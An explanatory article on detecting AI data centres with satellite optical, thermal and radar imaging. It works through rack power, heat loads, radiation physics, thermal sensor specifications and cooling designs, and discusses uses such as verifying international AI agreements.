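# Detecting AI accelerator clusters with satellite and thermal imaging

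## What is being looked for, and why look from orbit?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Training a leading model and answering its users each take many thousands of accelerators, so owners install them together in data centres, where fast networks join them into clusters. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, which is generally removed by rows of large cooling machines on the roof or on the ground outside. Because these machines and the heat they release are exposed to the sky, satellites might be used to find clusters and judge what goes on inside them. Analysts already do part of this with ordinary photographs of the cooling equipment, but it is much less clear what thermal cameras can add.

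### Racks, power and heat

The building block of a cluster is the rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds servers or trays of chips. *Hardware*, NVIDIA's guide to its GB200 NVL72 rack, lists consumption of about 120 kilowatts (kW) for 72 GPUs. Supermicro, which sells its own version, quotes 125 to 135 kW on a footprint of 0.6 by 1.07 metres, or roughly 200 kW per square metre of floor. Both power figures come from manufacturers, but they are close. Ordinary racks draw far less. In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), operators' answers for the most typical rack in their facilities averaged 11 kW, or 7.8 kW excluding a small number of very dense sites. The most common answer was 4 to 5 kW.

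Accelerators working on the same model constantly exchange intermediate results, and short connections make this faster and cheaper. The NVL72 links its 72 GPUs through copper cables at the back of the rack. Copper carries such fast signals only a short distance, so the designers pack the chips tightly. A cluster consists of many such racks. In NVIDIA's reference design (2025), eight racks form a unit that needs 1.2 megawatts (MW), and the design extends to 128 racks with 9,216 GPUs or more. At the same rate, 128 racks would need about 19 MW. Power demand per rack is still rising. For its newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA gives a figure of 40,000 GPUs for a 100 MW site, or 180 kW for every 72 GPUs, including their share of any other equipment the 100 MW supplies.

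Rack density matters from orbit, even though satellites cannot record the racks themselves. Dense racks put many megawatts into a modest building, and fans in the walls cannot remove that much heat. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that modern sites run liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips, transfer the heat to water, and release it through specialised equipment that has to stand outdoors, where satellites can record it.

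Nearly all the electrical energy that IT equipment consumes ends as heat, according to ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency organisation. Electrical resistance warms the transistors and wires, and friction turns the motion of the air that the fans push into heat. The equipment stores next to no energy, and the light that leaves through fibre-optic cables carries away a negligible amount. A site's heat load, meaning the heat it must get rid of, is therefore almost equal to the power it draws, so either can be estimated from the other.

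The power draw of a cluster of H100s, the NVIDIA GPUs that the field now uses as its standard unit of computing capacity, is easy to estimate from measurements of a single server. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power draw of a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory as it ran different workloads (*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*). Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 such servers, so multiplying the measured power by 1,250 gives an estimate for a cluster of that size.

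| What the servers are doing | One server | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | 2.3 MW |
| Training an image classifier, small batches | 4.68 kW | 5.9 MW |
| Training an image classifier, large batches | 6.26 kW | 7.8 MW |
| Training a language model | 7.92 kW | 9.9 MW |
| Stress test of all processors | 8.43 kW | 10.5 MW |
| Maker's rated maximum | 10.2 kW | 12.8 MW |

The measured rows are medians for a single machine, and the right-hand column assumes that 1,250 machines behave alike. No measured workload reached NVIDIA's rating in the last row. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025), which adds servers from a commercial operator, also reports no workload that reached it, and its highest average is 7.79 kW. So 10,000 busy H100s with their servers draw roughly 10 MW and release roughly the same amount as heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026),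 a study of how to enforce agreements on AI, uses the same round figure.

It is a little low for a whole site, because the servers also need network switches and storage, for which the research group Epoch AI adds 14 per cent. That brings the IT power, the draw of the computing equipment alone, to about 11 MW. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical supply. The industry calls the ratio of facility power to IT power the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. It averaged 1.52 over the year in the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, who add that recent builds routinely reach 1.3 or better. At 1.3, the site with 10,000 H100s draws nearly 15 MW, and the extra power also becomes heat.

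The largest sites are about a hundred times bigger. Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres, using estimates from satellite images, permits and company documents. Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic. These are the five largest sites in the database by IT power; the last column is calculated by division.

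| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 845 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,268 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 809 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 878 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 827 |

New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing, because Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips. Heat measures only power, so to estimate computing an analyst must know or guess the chip. Epoch AI often has to guess, so the last column partly reflects its assumptions about who buys which hardware. The 99 sites in the database together have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power capacity and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power capacity, the latter nearly twice the peak demand of New York City. On average,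 such sites draw 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity.

### Three kinds of imaging

Optical imaging records sunlight reflected from the ground, so it needs daylight and a clear sky. Its main advantage is detail. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group's analysts use free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites to date when land was cleared and roofs appeared, and buy images with a pixel size of 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a cooling unit. Such images show what equipment a site has, but they indicate much less reliably whether its chips are busy.

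Thermal infrared imaging records the radiation that objects emit because they are warm. It works at night because it needs no sunlight, but clouds block it, as they do visible light. The camera records only outer surfaces, such as a roof or the top of a cooling unit, and never the chips inside. Its pixels are also usually far coarser than those of the best optical cameras. Thermal imaging is useful because a site's warmth, unlike the presence of a fan, depends on what the site is doing.

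A radar satellite transmits microwaves and records the echoes. Esri, a maker of mapping software, gives the wavelengths as 7.5 millimetres to 1 metre, compared with at most 15 micrometres for cameras that work in visible light or thermal infrared. The Alaska Satellite Facility's *SAR* explains that waves this long pass through cloud and rain, by day or night. But they need a very large antenna to produce a sharp image. NASA Earthdata calculates that a satellite using 5-centimetre waves would need one about 4,250 metres long to resolve 10 metres. Engineers therefore combine many echoes collected along the orbit to imitate an antenna of that length, a method called synthetic aperture radar (SAR). In a pair of images in The Space Review's *Seeing through the storm*, clouds hide part of Intel's Ohio One construction site from the optical camera, while the radar image is complete. Radar echoes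 depend on shape and material and hardly at all on temperature, so radar can follow a data centre's construction through cloud but can't measure its heat.

### Who wants to look

Governments have the strongest reason to look. Several proposed international agreements would ban or supervise AI development above some amount of computing power, and a state that signed one would want to know that the others had no undeclared clusters. An inspector inside the building would learn far more than any satellite, but the other state has to let the inspector in. Satellites need nothing from the state under observation, which is the main reason to look from orbit. Koopmanschap and Barten contrast them with aircraft and drones, which need access to the state's airspace, and with monitoring of electricity use, which needs the cooperation of its utilities.

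Others look because the published record is patchy. A Federation of American Scientists study, *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, compared commercial announcements with satellite images, found inconsistencies, and concluded that company timelines and permits are not enough by themselves. Investors also have money at stake in these discrepancies. Vantor (2026), which sells satellite images, advertises monitoring that directs customers to sites where visible progress differs from reported progress. This is the vendor's description of its own product, but it shows who Vantor thinks will pay.

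Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) lists the general public among its intended users, along with researchers, policymakers and investors. People who live near a site may want to know how many generators or gas turbines it has. They can't always find this in permits, because some local governments don't post documents online and plans change after filing. Elsewhere, Epoch AI says that xAI, the company behind Colossus, may have installed gas turbines before it had permits.

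### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

The claim that satellites can detect AI data centres may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Finding an unknown site means searching a large area without an address. Epoch AI usually doesn't need to do this, because it learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, and then checks images. The closest it describes to such a search is in Madison County, Mississippi. Its staff had read that Amazon was building somewhere in the county, so they looked through images, noticed a large patch of cleared land, and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that its database held 46 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing power in early December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. The rest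 is not necessarily hidden, and much of it may be in smaller sites that nobody has catalogued yet.

Classifying a site means deciding whether a known building is a data centre or something else, such as a warehouse or a factory. Optical images work well for this. Epoch AI looks for a combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which warehouses and factories seldom have together.

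Telling whether a data centre holds accelerators is harder, because other facilities have similar equipment and give off similar heat. A steady load of 10 MW would also fit a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a large hospital campus, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the size of the load does not identify a facility as an AI site. Observers can also miss AI sites. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, but according to Epoch AI it can house tens of thousands of Trainium accelerators.

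How hard a site is working can change within the hour while the building stays the same, so counting cooling units gives its capacity but not its current activity. Heat should be a better measure, since by the Brookhaven figures 10,000 H100s give off about four times as much when training a language model as when idle. Epoch AI already uses thermal images to help determine when a data centre has begun to operate, but it takes them from drones, which fly far closer than any satellite. Even a perfect heat reading would leave some doubt about what the chips were doing. The server that Latif and colleagues tested drew 4.68 kW while training an image classifier with its GPUs only 36 per cent utilised. A cluster of 10,000 H100s giving off 5.9 MW might therefore be running all its chips on a similar job, or using a little under half of them to train a language model at full load while the rest sit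 idle.

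## How does server heat become a signal that a satellite can measure?

Only a tiny share of the heat that leaves a data centre is infrared radiation that a thermal camera can record. The rest leaves in air and water vapour, which the camera barely registers. Hardly anyone has published thermal measurements of AI sites, so estimates of the signal have to rely mostly on calculation. The physics is well established and fairly simple, though, and it answers many questions, including whether a satellite can record anything through the roof.

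### From the chip to the open air

Heat flows by itself only from warmer things to cooler ones, so its temperature drops at each stage on its way out of a building. A busy accelerator may run at 70 or 80 °C. The liquid in the metal plate on top of it is cooler, and the water that takes heat from that liquid is cooler still. The metal fins of the outdoor unit that releases the heat may be only 10 or 20 degrees above the outside air. Some sites use refrigeration to raise the temperature again before this last stage, which takes extra electricity. All the heat still gets out, but it leaves from a surface that is larger and cooler than the chip.

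Fans then pull outside air across the fins. If the air warms by 10 kelvin (K), equivalent to a rise of 10 degrees Celsius, removing 10 MW of heat takes about 1,000 kilograms of air per second. Cooling towers evaporate water instead, and the vapour carries most of the heat away.

A satellite records very little of this warm air. To record the ground, its camera has to work at wavelengths where air absorbs little radiation, and a gas that absorbs little at a given wavelength also emits little at that wavelength. The signal comes from the metal that warmed the air and from any wall or roof the exhaust blows across, because these surfaces do radiate at the wavelengths the camera records.

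### What a warm surface radiates

Planck's law describes how much a perfect emitter radiates at each wavelength, which depends only on its temperature. A warmer emitter radiates more at every wavelength, and its radiation peaks at a shorter wavelength. The Sun's surface, at about 5,800 K, radiates most strongly in visible light. A roof at 300 K (27 °C) radiates most strongly near 10 micrometres.

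Thermal cameras use two bands. eoPortal's *Thermal Imaging*, an entry in an online directory of satellite missions, gives them as 3 to 5 micrometres (mid-wave infrared) and 8 to 14 micrometres (long-wave infrared). In both, everyday objects emit enough radiation to measure, and the air lets most of it through. By Planck's law, a surface at 300 K emits about six times as much at 11 micrometres as at 4.5. But if it warms to 315 K, its emission rises by 66 per cent at 4.5 micrometres and by only 23 per cent at 11. Mid-wave emission is therefore weaker, but it changes proportionally more with temperature.

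Adding up the radiation at all wavelengths gives the Stefan-Boltzmann law:

M = εσT⁴

Here M is the power that each square metre radiates, T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, is a number from 0 to 1 that describes how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter. A surface at 300 K with an emissivity of 0.95 radiates 436 watts per square metre. Roads, roofs and fields all radiate in a similar way, even with no computers nearby.

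An analyst therefore looks for the extra radiation from a surface that is a little warmer than its surroundings. When the temperature difference ΔT is small, a linear form of the law is accurate enough:

ΔM ≈ 4εσT³ΔT

Near 300 K, with the same emissivity, a surface emits 5.8 watts per square metre more for each kelvin of warming, an increase of 1.3 per cent. The linear form gives slightly low values for larger differences. For a 15 K difference, it gives 87 watts per square metre, while the full law gives 94.

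### Why bare metal looks cold

The camera measures radiation, and software converts this into a temperature. The simplest result is the brightness temperature, which is the temperature a perfect emitter would need to give the same reading. This is close to the true temperature for most materials, because concrete, tarmac, soil, plants and ordinary paint all have emissivities of about 0.9 or more. Bare metal is the main exception. SatVu, the British company that operates the HotSat thermal satellites, puts the emissivity of some shiny industrial roofs at around 0.1 in *Unlocking the power of Mid-Wave Infrared*.

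An opaque surface that emits poorly reflects well, so a bare metal roof reflects the sky into the camera, and a clear sky is very cold in the thermal infrared. If the roof is at 300 K (27 °C) with an emissivity of 0.1, and the sky above it has a brightness temperature of 230 K at 11 micrometres, the camera measures a brightness temperature of about 240 K (−33 °C), which is about 60 °C below the roof's actual temperature.

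Before the first HotSat launch, engineers flew its thermal camera over north-west England at night in a light aircraft, at a height of 2,400 metres. According to eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*, the dark objects in the image of the Birkenhead docks are probably buildings with metal roofs. Two buildings at the Stanlow oil refinery appeared as black rectangles, which the entry attributes to low emissivity and low heat loss.

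Bare metal also weakens the signal from a change in temperature. With an emissivity of 0.1, each kelvin of warming adds only about 0.6 watts per square metre, a tenth of what a painted surface would add. This could make cooling equipment, which is largely metal, much harder to detect. However, manufacturers commonly paint the casings, and the gaps between fins act as cavities. Radiation bouncing between the surfaces of a cavity picks up more emission at each bounce, so a deep opening radiates much better than a flat sheet of the same metal. How much better a real unit radiates when seen from directly above depends on its design and would have to be measured.

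Much smaller differences in emissivity matter too. If two roofs are both at 300 K under the same clear sky, but one has an emissivity of 0.95 and the other 0.90, their brightness temperatures at 11 micrometres differ by 2.6 K. Software can correct for this if the analyst knows the materials. eoPortal describes methods that estimate land surface temperature by combining measurements at several wavelengths with models of the air and land cover. A camera with a single thermal band provides fewer measurements for this, and SatVu has been developing its own correction.

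### What the air takes away

As the radiation rises, the air absorbs part of it, even in the clearest bands, and adds some of its own. Water vapour is the main cause in the long-wave band. If 80 per cent of the radiation gets through, a contrast of 15 K at the surface shrinks to about 12 K at the satellite. Dry winter air lets through more than 80 per cent, and humid tropical air lets through much less.

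The atmosphere interferes less with detecting a site than with measuring its temperature. The air over a cooling unit is much the same as the air over the car park next to it, so it weakens the thermal contrast between them without creating a false one. To measure an actual temperature, an analyst has to correct for the air using its humidity and temperature at each height on that day, and an error in either makes the result less accurate.

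### Why the roof hides the hall

Suppose a server hall is at 30 °C on a night when the outside air is at 10 °C. A well-insulated roof lets through about 0.25 watts per square metre for each kelvin of difference, so 5 watts leak through every square metre. The outer surface warms until it loses those 5 watts to the sky and the wind. In a light wind, it loses about 25 watts per square metre for each kelvin of warming, so it warms by 0.2 K. In still air, it loses closer to 10 watts per square metre for each kelvin, so it warms by 0.5 K.

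Heat leaking through the roof warms it by only a few tenths of a kelvin, and a difference in paint or roofing felt between neighbouring buildings could easily have ten times the effect. Even a perfect measurement of this warming would reveal little about the servers. Operators hold the hall near a set temperature whether the chips are busy or idle, so the leak hardly changes with the load. Over a roof of 10,000 square metres, the leak is 50 kW, or 0.5% of a 10 MW heat load. On a hot afternoon the hall may even be cooler than the air outside, in which case heat flows down through the roof.

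### How much heat the cooling equipment shows

The outdoor equipment is much more promising. Suppose that a site with a heat load of 10 MW has 500 square metres of cooling equipment, and that the upward-facing surfaces are 15 K warmer than their surroundings. Both figures are assumptions, and they vary with the type of cooling. The linear formula then gives

500 m² × 5.8 W/m²K × 15 K ≈ 44 kW

of extra radiation, or about 0.4 per cent of the heat load. (The full law gives 47 kW, still under half a per cent.) Nearly everything else leaves with the air.

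This share varies, so it is hard to infer the heat load from the radiation. If the operator runs the fans faster, more air passes over the fins, and the metal stays cooler while shedding the same 10 MW. Two sites with equal loads can also differ in surface temperature if one has larger cooling units. To estimate the load in megawatts, an analyst needs either details of the cooling equipment or readings from the same site at a known load.

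The 44 kW also spreads over the whole sky. A one-square-metre telescope mirror 500 kilometres up would catch about 0.06 millionths of a watt of it. Modern detectors can measure so little power. Whether the site stands out usually depends on the width of the pixel, because a pixel records the average of everything inside it.

If warm equipment fills a fraction f of a pixel, the pixel warms by roughly f times the contrast. The Landsat satellites, which the United States runs for public land mapping, have thermal pixels 100 metres wide, each covering 10,000 square metres. If one pixel contains all 500 square metres of equipment, the equipment fills 5 per cent of it and raises its temperature by 0.05 × 15 K, or 0.75 K. If the equipment lies where four pixels meet, each may warm by only 0.2 K. The HotSat cameras have pixels 3.5 metres wide, each covering 12.25 square metres. The same equipment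 fills about 40 of these pixels, and nearly all of them show the full contrast of 15 K, except those along its edges.

This averaging weakens the signal less at larger sites. At the same ratio of equipment to load, a site with a 1,000 MW heat load would have 50,000 square metres of cooling equipment, enough to fill five Landsat pixels. The equipment stands in rows between and beside the buildings, so few pixels would contain only equipment, but the average temperature rise would still be several kelvin over a large area.

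### Noise and clutter

A sensor's noise is the random variation in its readings when nothing on the ground changes. Engineers express it as a noise-equivalent temperature difference. *Technical Specifications*, from the German thermal satellite operator constellr, defines this as the smallest temperature difference the sensor can resolve. For Landsat it is around 0.05 K. A warming of 0.75 K is about fifteen times that, so it is easy to measure by this standard.

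The ground varies far more than that. At noon in summer, sunlight may deliver 800 watts to each square metre of a roof. A black roof absorbs about 90 per cent of this and a white one perhaps 30 per cent. With the same light wind as before, the black roof ends up about 19 K warmer than the white one. These differences shrink after sunset but persist. HotSat-2 images of Riyadh at night show roads still giving off the day's heat, according to SatNow's *SatVu Begins Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Imaging Satellite*. In the night image of Birkenhead, the large bright areas were small lakes, which cool more slowly than land.

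A Landsat image may therefore contain thousands of pixels that are 0.75 K warmer than their neighbours for reasons unrelated to computers. The 10 MW site cannot be identified from a single image, even though the sensor detects its warmth. Comparing the same pixels before and after construction removes some of this clutter, but a new data centre also replaces grass with roofs and tarmac, and that change alone warms the ground.

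With 3.5-metre pixels, the noise is much greater than Landsat's, but the contrast is even greater. The warm pixels also form a pattern, such as a row of rectangles beside a long building, that looks different from a road or a lake. An analyst can also lay the thermal image over an optical one to see which objects are warm.

### The sensors in orbit and on the way

The table applies the same example to the main sensors. The HotSat figures come from SatVu's partners and resellers, and the rest are rounded nominal values. The "Warming" column gives the temperature rise in a single pixel that contains all 500 square metres of equipment at 15 K above its surroundings.

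| Sensor | Thermal bands (micrometres) | Pixel size | Revisit time | Sensitivity | Warming | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 10.6–12.5 | 100 m | 16 days each, 8 together | about 0.05 K | 0.75 K | Free |
| ECOSTRESS | 8–12.5 | about 70 m | 1–5 days, at varying hours | about 0.1 K | 1.5 K | Free |
| VIIRS | 3.7 and 11.5 | 375 m | at least twice a day | a few tenths of a kelvin | 0.05 K | Free |
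| Sentinel-3 | 3.7, 10.9 and 12 | 1 km | about a day | under 0.1 K | under 0.01 K | Free |
| HotSat-2 | 3.7–4.95 at night, 4.3–4.95 by day | 3.5 m | 1 day | about 2 K | 15 K, in some 40 pixels | Commercial |
| HotSat-3 | as HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | under a day with HotSat-2 | as HotSat-2 | as HotSat-2 | Not yet in service |
| TRISHNA | 8–12 | about 60 m | about 3 days | about 0.2 K (target) | 2.1 K | Planned |
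| LSTM | 8–12.5 | about 50 m | about 2 days with two satellites | about 0.2 K (target) | 3 K | Planned |

ECOSTRESS is a NASA instrument on the International Space Station. VIIRS flies on American weather satellites, and Sentinel-3 is a European satellite series for monitoring oceans and land. VIIRS and Sentinel-3 cover nearly the whole Earth every day, but their pixels are so wide that averaging across each one hides the 10 MW site. Sentinel-3C launched on 15 September 2026, according to ESA's *FLEX and Sentinel-3C launched*. It will add coverage after its initial checks, but its pixels are no finer than its predecessors'.

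A mission document from NASA JPL (2023), which develops NASA's SBG thermal mission, listed the French-Indian TRISHNA mission and the European LSTM mission as planned. The guidance for SBG specifies pixels of 60 metres or less, a revisit time of three days or less and noise of no more than 0.2 K. Together the three missions could image places on the equator as often as once a day. The 10 MW site would warm their pixels by two or three kelvin at best, which is a clear gain over Landsat but still only about as large as the difference between two kinds of roof.

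Commercial operators are filling the gap between 60-metre and 3.5-metre pixels. constellr launched its first satellite in January 2025, and ESA lists 30-metre land surface temperature products from the company's two satellites, with industrial sites among the possible uses. If the camera's own pixels are also 30 metres across, the example site would make one of them read about 8 K warmer. In 2025 the company gave a revisit time of under four days at the equator and under three days at latitudes of 40 degrees or more.

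### What HotSat-2 can and can't measure

HotSat-2 is the sensor best suited to individual cooling units. Its predecessor, HotSat-1, launched in June 2023 and failed that December. HotSat-2 launched on 30 March 2026, into an orbit 512 kilometres high according to WMO's *Satellite* record. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported that SatVu opened it to customers on 29 June. The reseller UP42's *SatVu* page gives a scene size of 4.5 by 3.5 kilometres, which is ample for one site but very small for a search. The page also shows a HotSat-2 image of a data centre in Abilene, Texas, but gives no temperatures for it.

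SatVu chose the mid-wave band partly to save money. Mid-wave detectors need less extreme cooling than long-wave ones, and versions with more pixels were available. The telescope can also be smaller. The finest detail a telescope can resolve depends on the wavelength divided by the width of its mirror, so a mirror working at 11 micrometres has to be about two and a half times as wide as one working at 4.5 micrometres to resolve the same detail. But sunlight contains some mid-wave radiation, which the ground reflects into the camera, so by day HotSat puts a filter in front of the detector and uses only the longer wavelengths of its band.

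Achieving the advertised revisit time means accepting larger pixels than advertised in some images. ESA's *About HotSat-1* gives a pixel size of 3.5 metres for a view straight down and 6.8 metres for a view tilted by 45 degrees. At 40 degrees latitude, HotSat-1 needed tilts of up to 45 degrees to return to a site every day. With tilts of up to 30 degrees, it took two days. At 6.8 metres, the example site's equipment fills about 11 pixels instead of 40, and a wall may hide part of it in a tilted view. HotSat-2 follows the same design, so a similar trade-off probably applies.

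ESA put HotSat-1's sensitivity at 2 K or better, which is about 40 times coarser than Landsat's. *HotSat Uncertainty Budget* (McMillan, 2026), presented at a meeting of calibration specialists, sets out the errors in more detail. McMillan works for SatVu, so these are the company's own estimates, though they are more candid than its advertising. Uneven response between pixels typically contributes 2 K. Radiation from the telescope itself contributes another 2 K, and 9 K in the worst cases. Uncertainty about how much radiation the telescope transmits contributes 2.5 K. If these errors and two minor ones are independent, they combine to just under 4 K. That total excludes errors from the atmosphere, which SatVu had yet to add, and the company had not yet done the same evaluation for HotSat-2.

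These errors matter less when comparing objects within one image than when comparing images from different dates. The telescope's contributions shift the whole image in the same direction, so they nearly cancel when an analyst compares a cooling unit with the yard around it. The remaining error is mostly unevenness between pixels, and a contrast of 15 K is more than seven times as large. Averaging over 40 pixels would reduce purely random noise from 2 K to 0.3 K, but McMillan classes the unevenness as structured, which means that neighbouring pixels may share the same error and averaging helps less. Comparing temperatures on two dates is riskier because the telescope's errors may change in between, so a cooling unit that reads 3 K warmer in June than in May may not have changed temperature.

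SatVu combines several frames from one pass to reduce noise. Its *Thermal Imagery* product gives relative values, where zero is the coldest pixel in the image. These values show which unit is warmer than its neighbour, but they do not give a temperature. Because the scale resets with each image, comparisons over time require the separate surface brightness temperature product, which UP42 includes in the same bundle. UP42 gives the imagery's positional accuracy as 15 metres, about four pixels, so an analyst must align the image with an optical one to tell which unit is warm.

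The launch of HotSat-3 has been delayed. In April 2026, McMillan (2026) gave a timetable in *SatVu Update* that still had the satellite launched by the middle of the year, with at least two revisits a day. By the end of that month, SatVu (2026) said only that it would join later in the year. When the first HotSat-2 images came out, the manufacturer, SSTL, described HotSat-3 as in the final stages of assembly and testing. It does not appear to have launched by early December. The 10 to 20 revisits a day that SatVu advertises are for a planned constellation of nine satellites, of which one is working.

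### The claim that it looks inside buildings

People give off too little heat for HotSat-2 to detect their movements inside a building. Before the launch, The National nevertheless wrote that it could show "detailed human activity inside a structure". SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns* conceded that the satellite is no X-ray camera, but also said it can detect movement inside buildings. Someone sitting still gives off about 100 watts. Even if all of it escaped through 10 square metres of roof directly overhead, the roof would warm by 0.4 K in a light wind, a fifth of what HotSat-1 was specified to detect. The roof would also warm and cool far too slowly to show anyone's movements. A person standing in the open would be no easier to detect, because they would fill about 4 per cent of a pixel and, at 10 K warmer than the ground, raise its temperature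 by the same 0.4 K.

SatVu itself claims only that its images pick up "the thermal signal of operations inside facilities", and gives hot-running machinery as an example. This is reasonable if the heat reaches an outer surface. An uninsulated steel shed may lose 5 watts per square metre for each kelvin of difference between indoor and outdoor air, twenty times as much as the insulated roof, so a hall 20 K warmer than the air outside would warm its roof by about 4 K. Furnaces, flare stacks and warm-water outlets are easier still to detect. *İngiltere'den kritik hamle*, in the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet, is roughly right that the system detects traces of heat from which an analyst can infer what is running, and does not photograph what is behind walls.

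Nearly all of SatVu's published successes involve that kind of site. It reports detecting activity at an oil refinery in Santiago de Cuba two days before the Cuban authorities announced it, and warm water from the nuclear site at Yongbyon in North Korea. Both accounts are the vendor's own, and they are only an analogy for data centres, because parts of a refinery are hundreds of degrees hotter than any cooling unit.

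The National also called the cameras 30 times more powerful than those of Landsat and the European programme. For Landsat, this is true of pixel width, since its pixels are 100 metres wide, about 29 times the cameras' 3.5 metres, but Landsat is much more sensitive to temperature.

### What intelligence agencies may have

Public specifications do not show what government satellites can do. The National reports that the United States is thought to have powerful thermal satellites, whose images it shares only within the Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The number, pixel size and sensitivity of these satellites are secret. In November 2026, *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (Faleti, 2026) reported that the company Hydrosat would develop high-resolution thermal imaging for states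 that want their own intelligence missions.

The width of a spy satellite's mirror gives a rough upper limit on the thermal detail it could resolve. In 2012 the US agency that runs spy satellites gave NASA two spare telescopes with mirrors 2.4 metres wide. From an altitude of 300 kilometres, a mirror that wide could separate details of about 0.6 metres at a wavelength of 4 micrometres and about 1.5 metres at 10 micrometres. These figures don't show that such a telescope has ever carried a thermal camera. One that did, with noise as low as Landsat's, could probably measure individual fans on a cooling unit and tell which were blowing warm air.

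A better camera would still measure only the surface of an insulated roof. It would measure the difference of a few tenths of a kelvin more precisely, but analysts would still have to separate that difference from the effects of paint, dirt and the previous day's sunshine.

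## How does the cooling layout change what is visible?

The 10 MW example assumed 500 square metres of cooling equipment, 15 K warmer than its surroundings. Real sites differ in both area and temperature because engineers can remove the same heat in several ways. The extra radiation depends on that area and temperature, not directly on the heat load, so a site that produces more heat can give a weaker signal than one that produces less.

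Engineers choose different cooling equipment for similar loads. Schneider Electric's *7392 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-Cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB200)* is a design for a room of 3,456 GPUs. It uses fluid coolers, which are outdoor radiators, with "adiabatic assist", meaning that on hot days evaporating water cools the incoming air before it reaches the radiator. Schneider Electric's *7,536 kW, Tier III, IEC, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB300)* is a design for the same number of newer GPUs with only 2 per cent more power, but it uses chillers.

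Few published sources give surface temperatures for cooling equipment at AI sites, so the temperatures below are calculations or typical engineering values unless attributed to a source.

### Chillers and dry coolers

An air-cooled chiller works like a refrigerator. A refrigerant absorbs heat from the building's water and evaporates, and a compressor squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the outside air. The vapour then condenses inside finned coils while fans pull air across them. The coils typically run 10 to 20 K hotter than the air. The compressor's electricity also becomes heat, so if the chiller uses one unit of electricity to move four units of heat, it releases 12.5 MW for every 10 MW from the servers.

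The fans usually sit on top and blow upward. A camera directly overhead records the top of the casing, the fan blades and, between the blades, part of the coils. The exhaust air warms the casing and blades to temperatures between those of the outside air and the coils. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI identified rows of chillers with 24 fans each around the buildings. In a sharp thermal image, these rows should appear as long warm stripes.

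The same chillers on a roof would have a different background. On a clear night a roof radiates heat to the sky and can become several kelvin colder than the air, so a warm unit stands out more than it would against concrete in a yard, which holds the day's heat for longer. On a sunny afternoon a dark roof may be hotter than the chillers, which then look like cool patches.

Dry coolers and chillers look much alike from above because both have fans over finned coils. A dry cooler has no compressor, however, so it can shed heat only while the liquid in its coils is warmer than the outdoor air. That liquid is either the coolant that collected the heat indoors or water heated by that coolant. NVIDIA compares dry coolers to car radiators and warns that they may struggle in warm places unless the computers tolerate warm liquid. It also describes pumped refrigerant systems, which carry heat to outdoor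 exchangers without large compressors.

At a given airflow, the heat a coil sheds is proportional to its area multiplied by its temperature above the air. Engineers can therefore shed the same heat with large, slightly warm coils or small, much warmer ones. The extra radiation depends on nearly the same product, so it hardly changes between the two designs. For example, 500 square metres of equipment at 15 K above its surroundings and 250 square metres at 30 K would each warm a single Landsat pixel by 0.75 K. The smaller, hotter equipment would be easier to pick out with HotSat-2's 3.5-metre pixels.

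### Why a cooling tower can look cool

In a cooling tower, warm water trickles over a stack of plastic sheets while a fan draws air through it. Part of the water evaporates and takes heat from the rest. Evaporating one kilogram at these temperatures takes about 2.45 million joules, the heat of vaporisation. If evaporation removes all the heat from a 10 MW site, the tower evaporates

10,000,000 W ÷ 2,450,000 J/kg ≈ 4.1 kg of water per second,

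or about 350 tonnes a day.

According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, conventional tower systems use about 2.6 million gallons of water per megawatt per year. For 10 MW, that is 3.1 kilograms per second, three quarters of the calculated rate. The difference is plausible because towers also shed some heat by warming the air, and few sites run at full load all year.

Evaporation lets a cooling tower cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air. The limit is the wet-bulb temperature, which a wet surface reaches in moving air. If the air is at 20 °C with 50 per cent relative humidity, and the tower cools water from 28 to 18 °C using an equal mass of air, the exhaust leaves at about 26 °C, only 6 K warmer than the surrounding air. On a dry afternoon at 35 °C and 20 per cent humidity, a similar tower would cool water from 33 to 23 °C and blow out air at about 29 °C. Its fan openings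 would be about 6 K cooler than the surrounding air, and the difference from the sunlit ground would be even larger.

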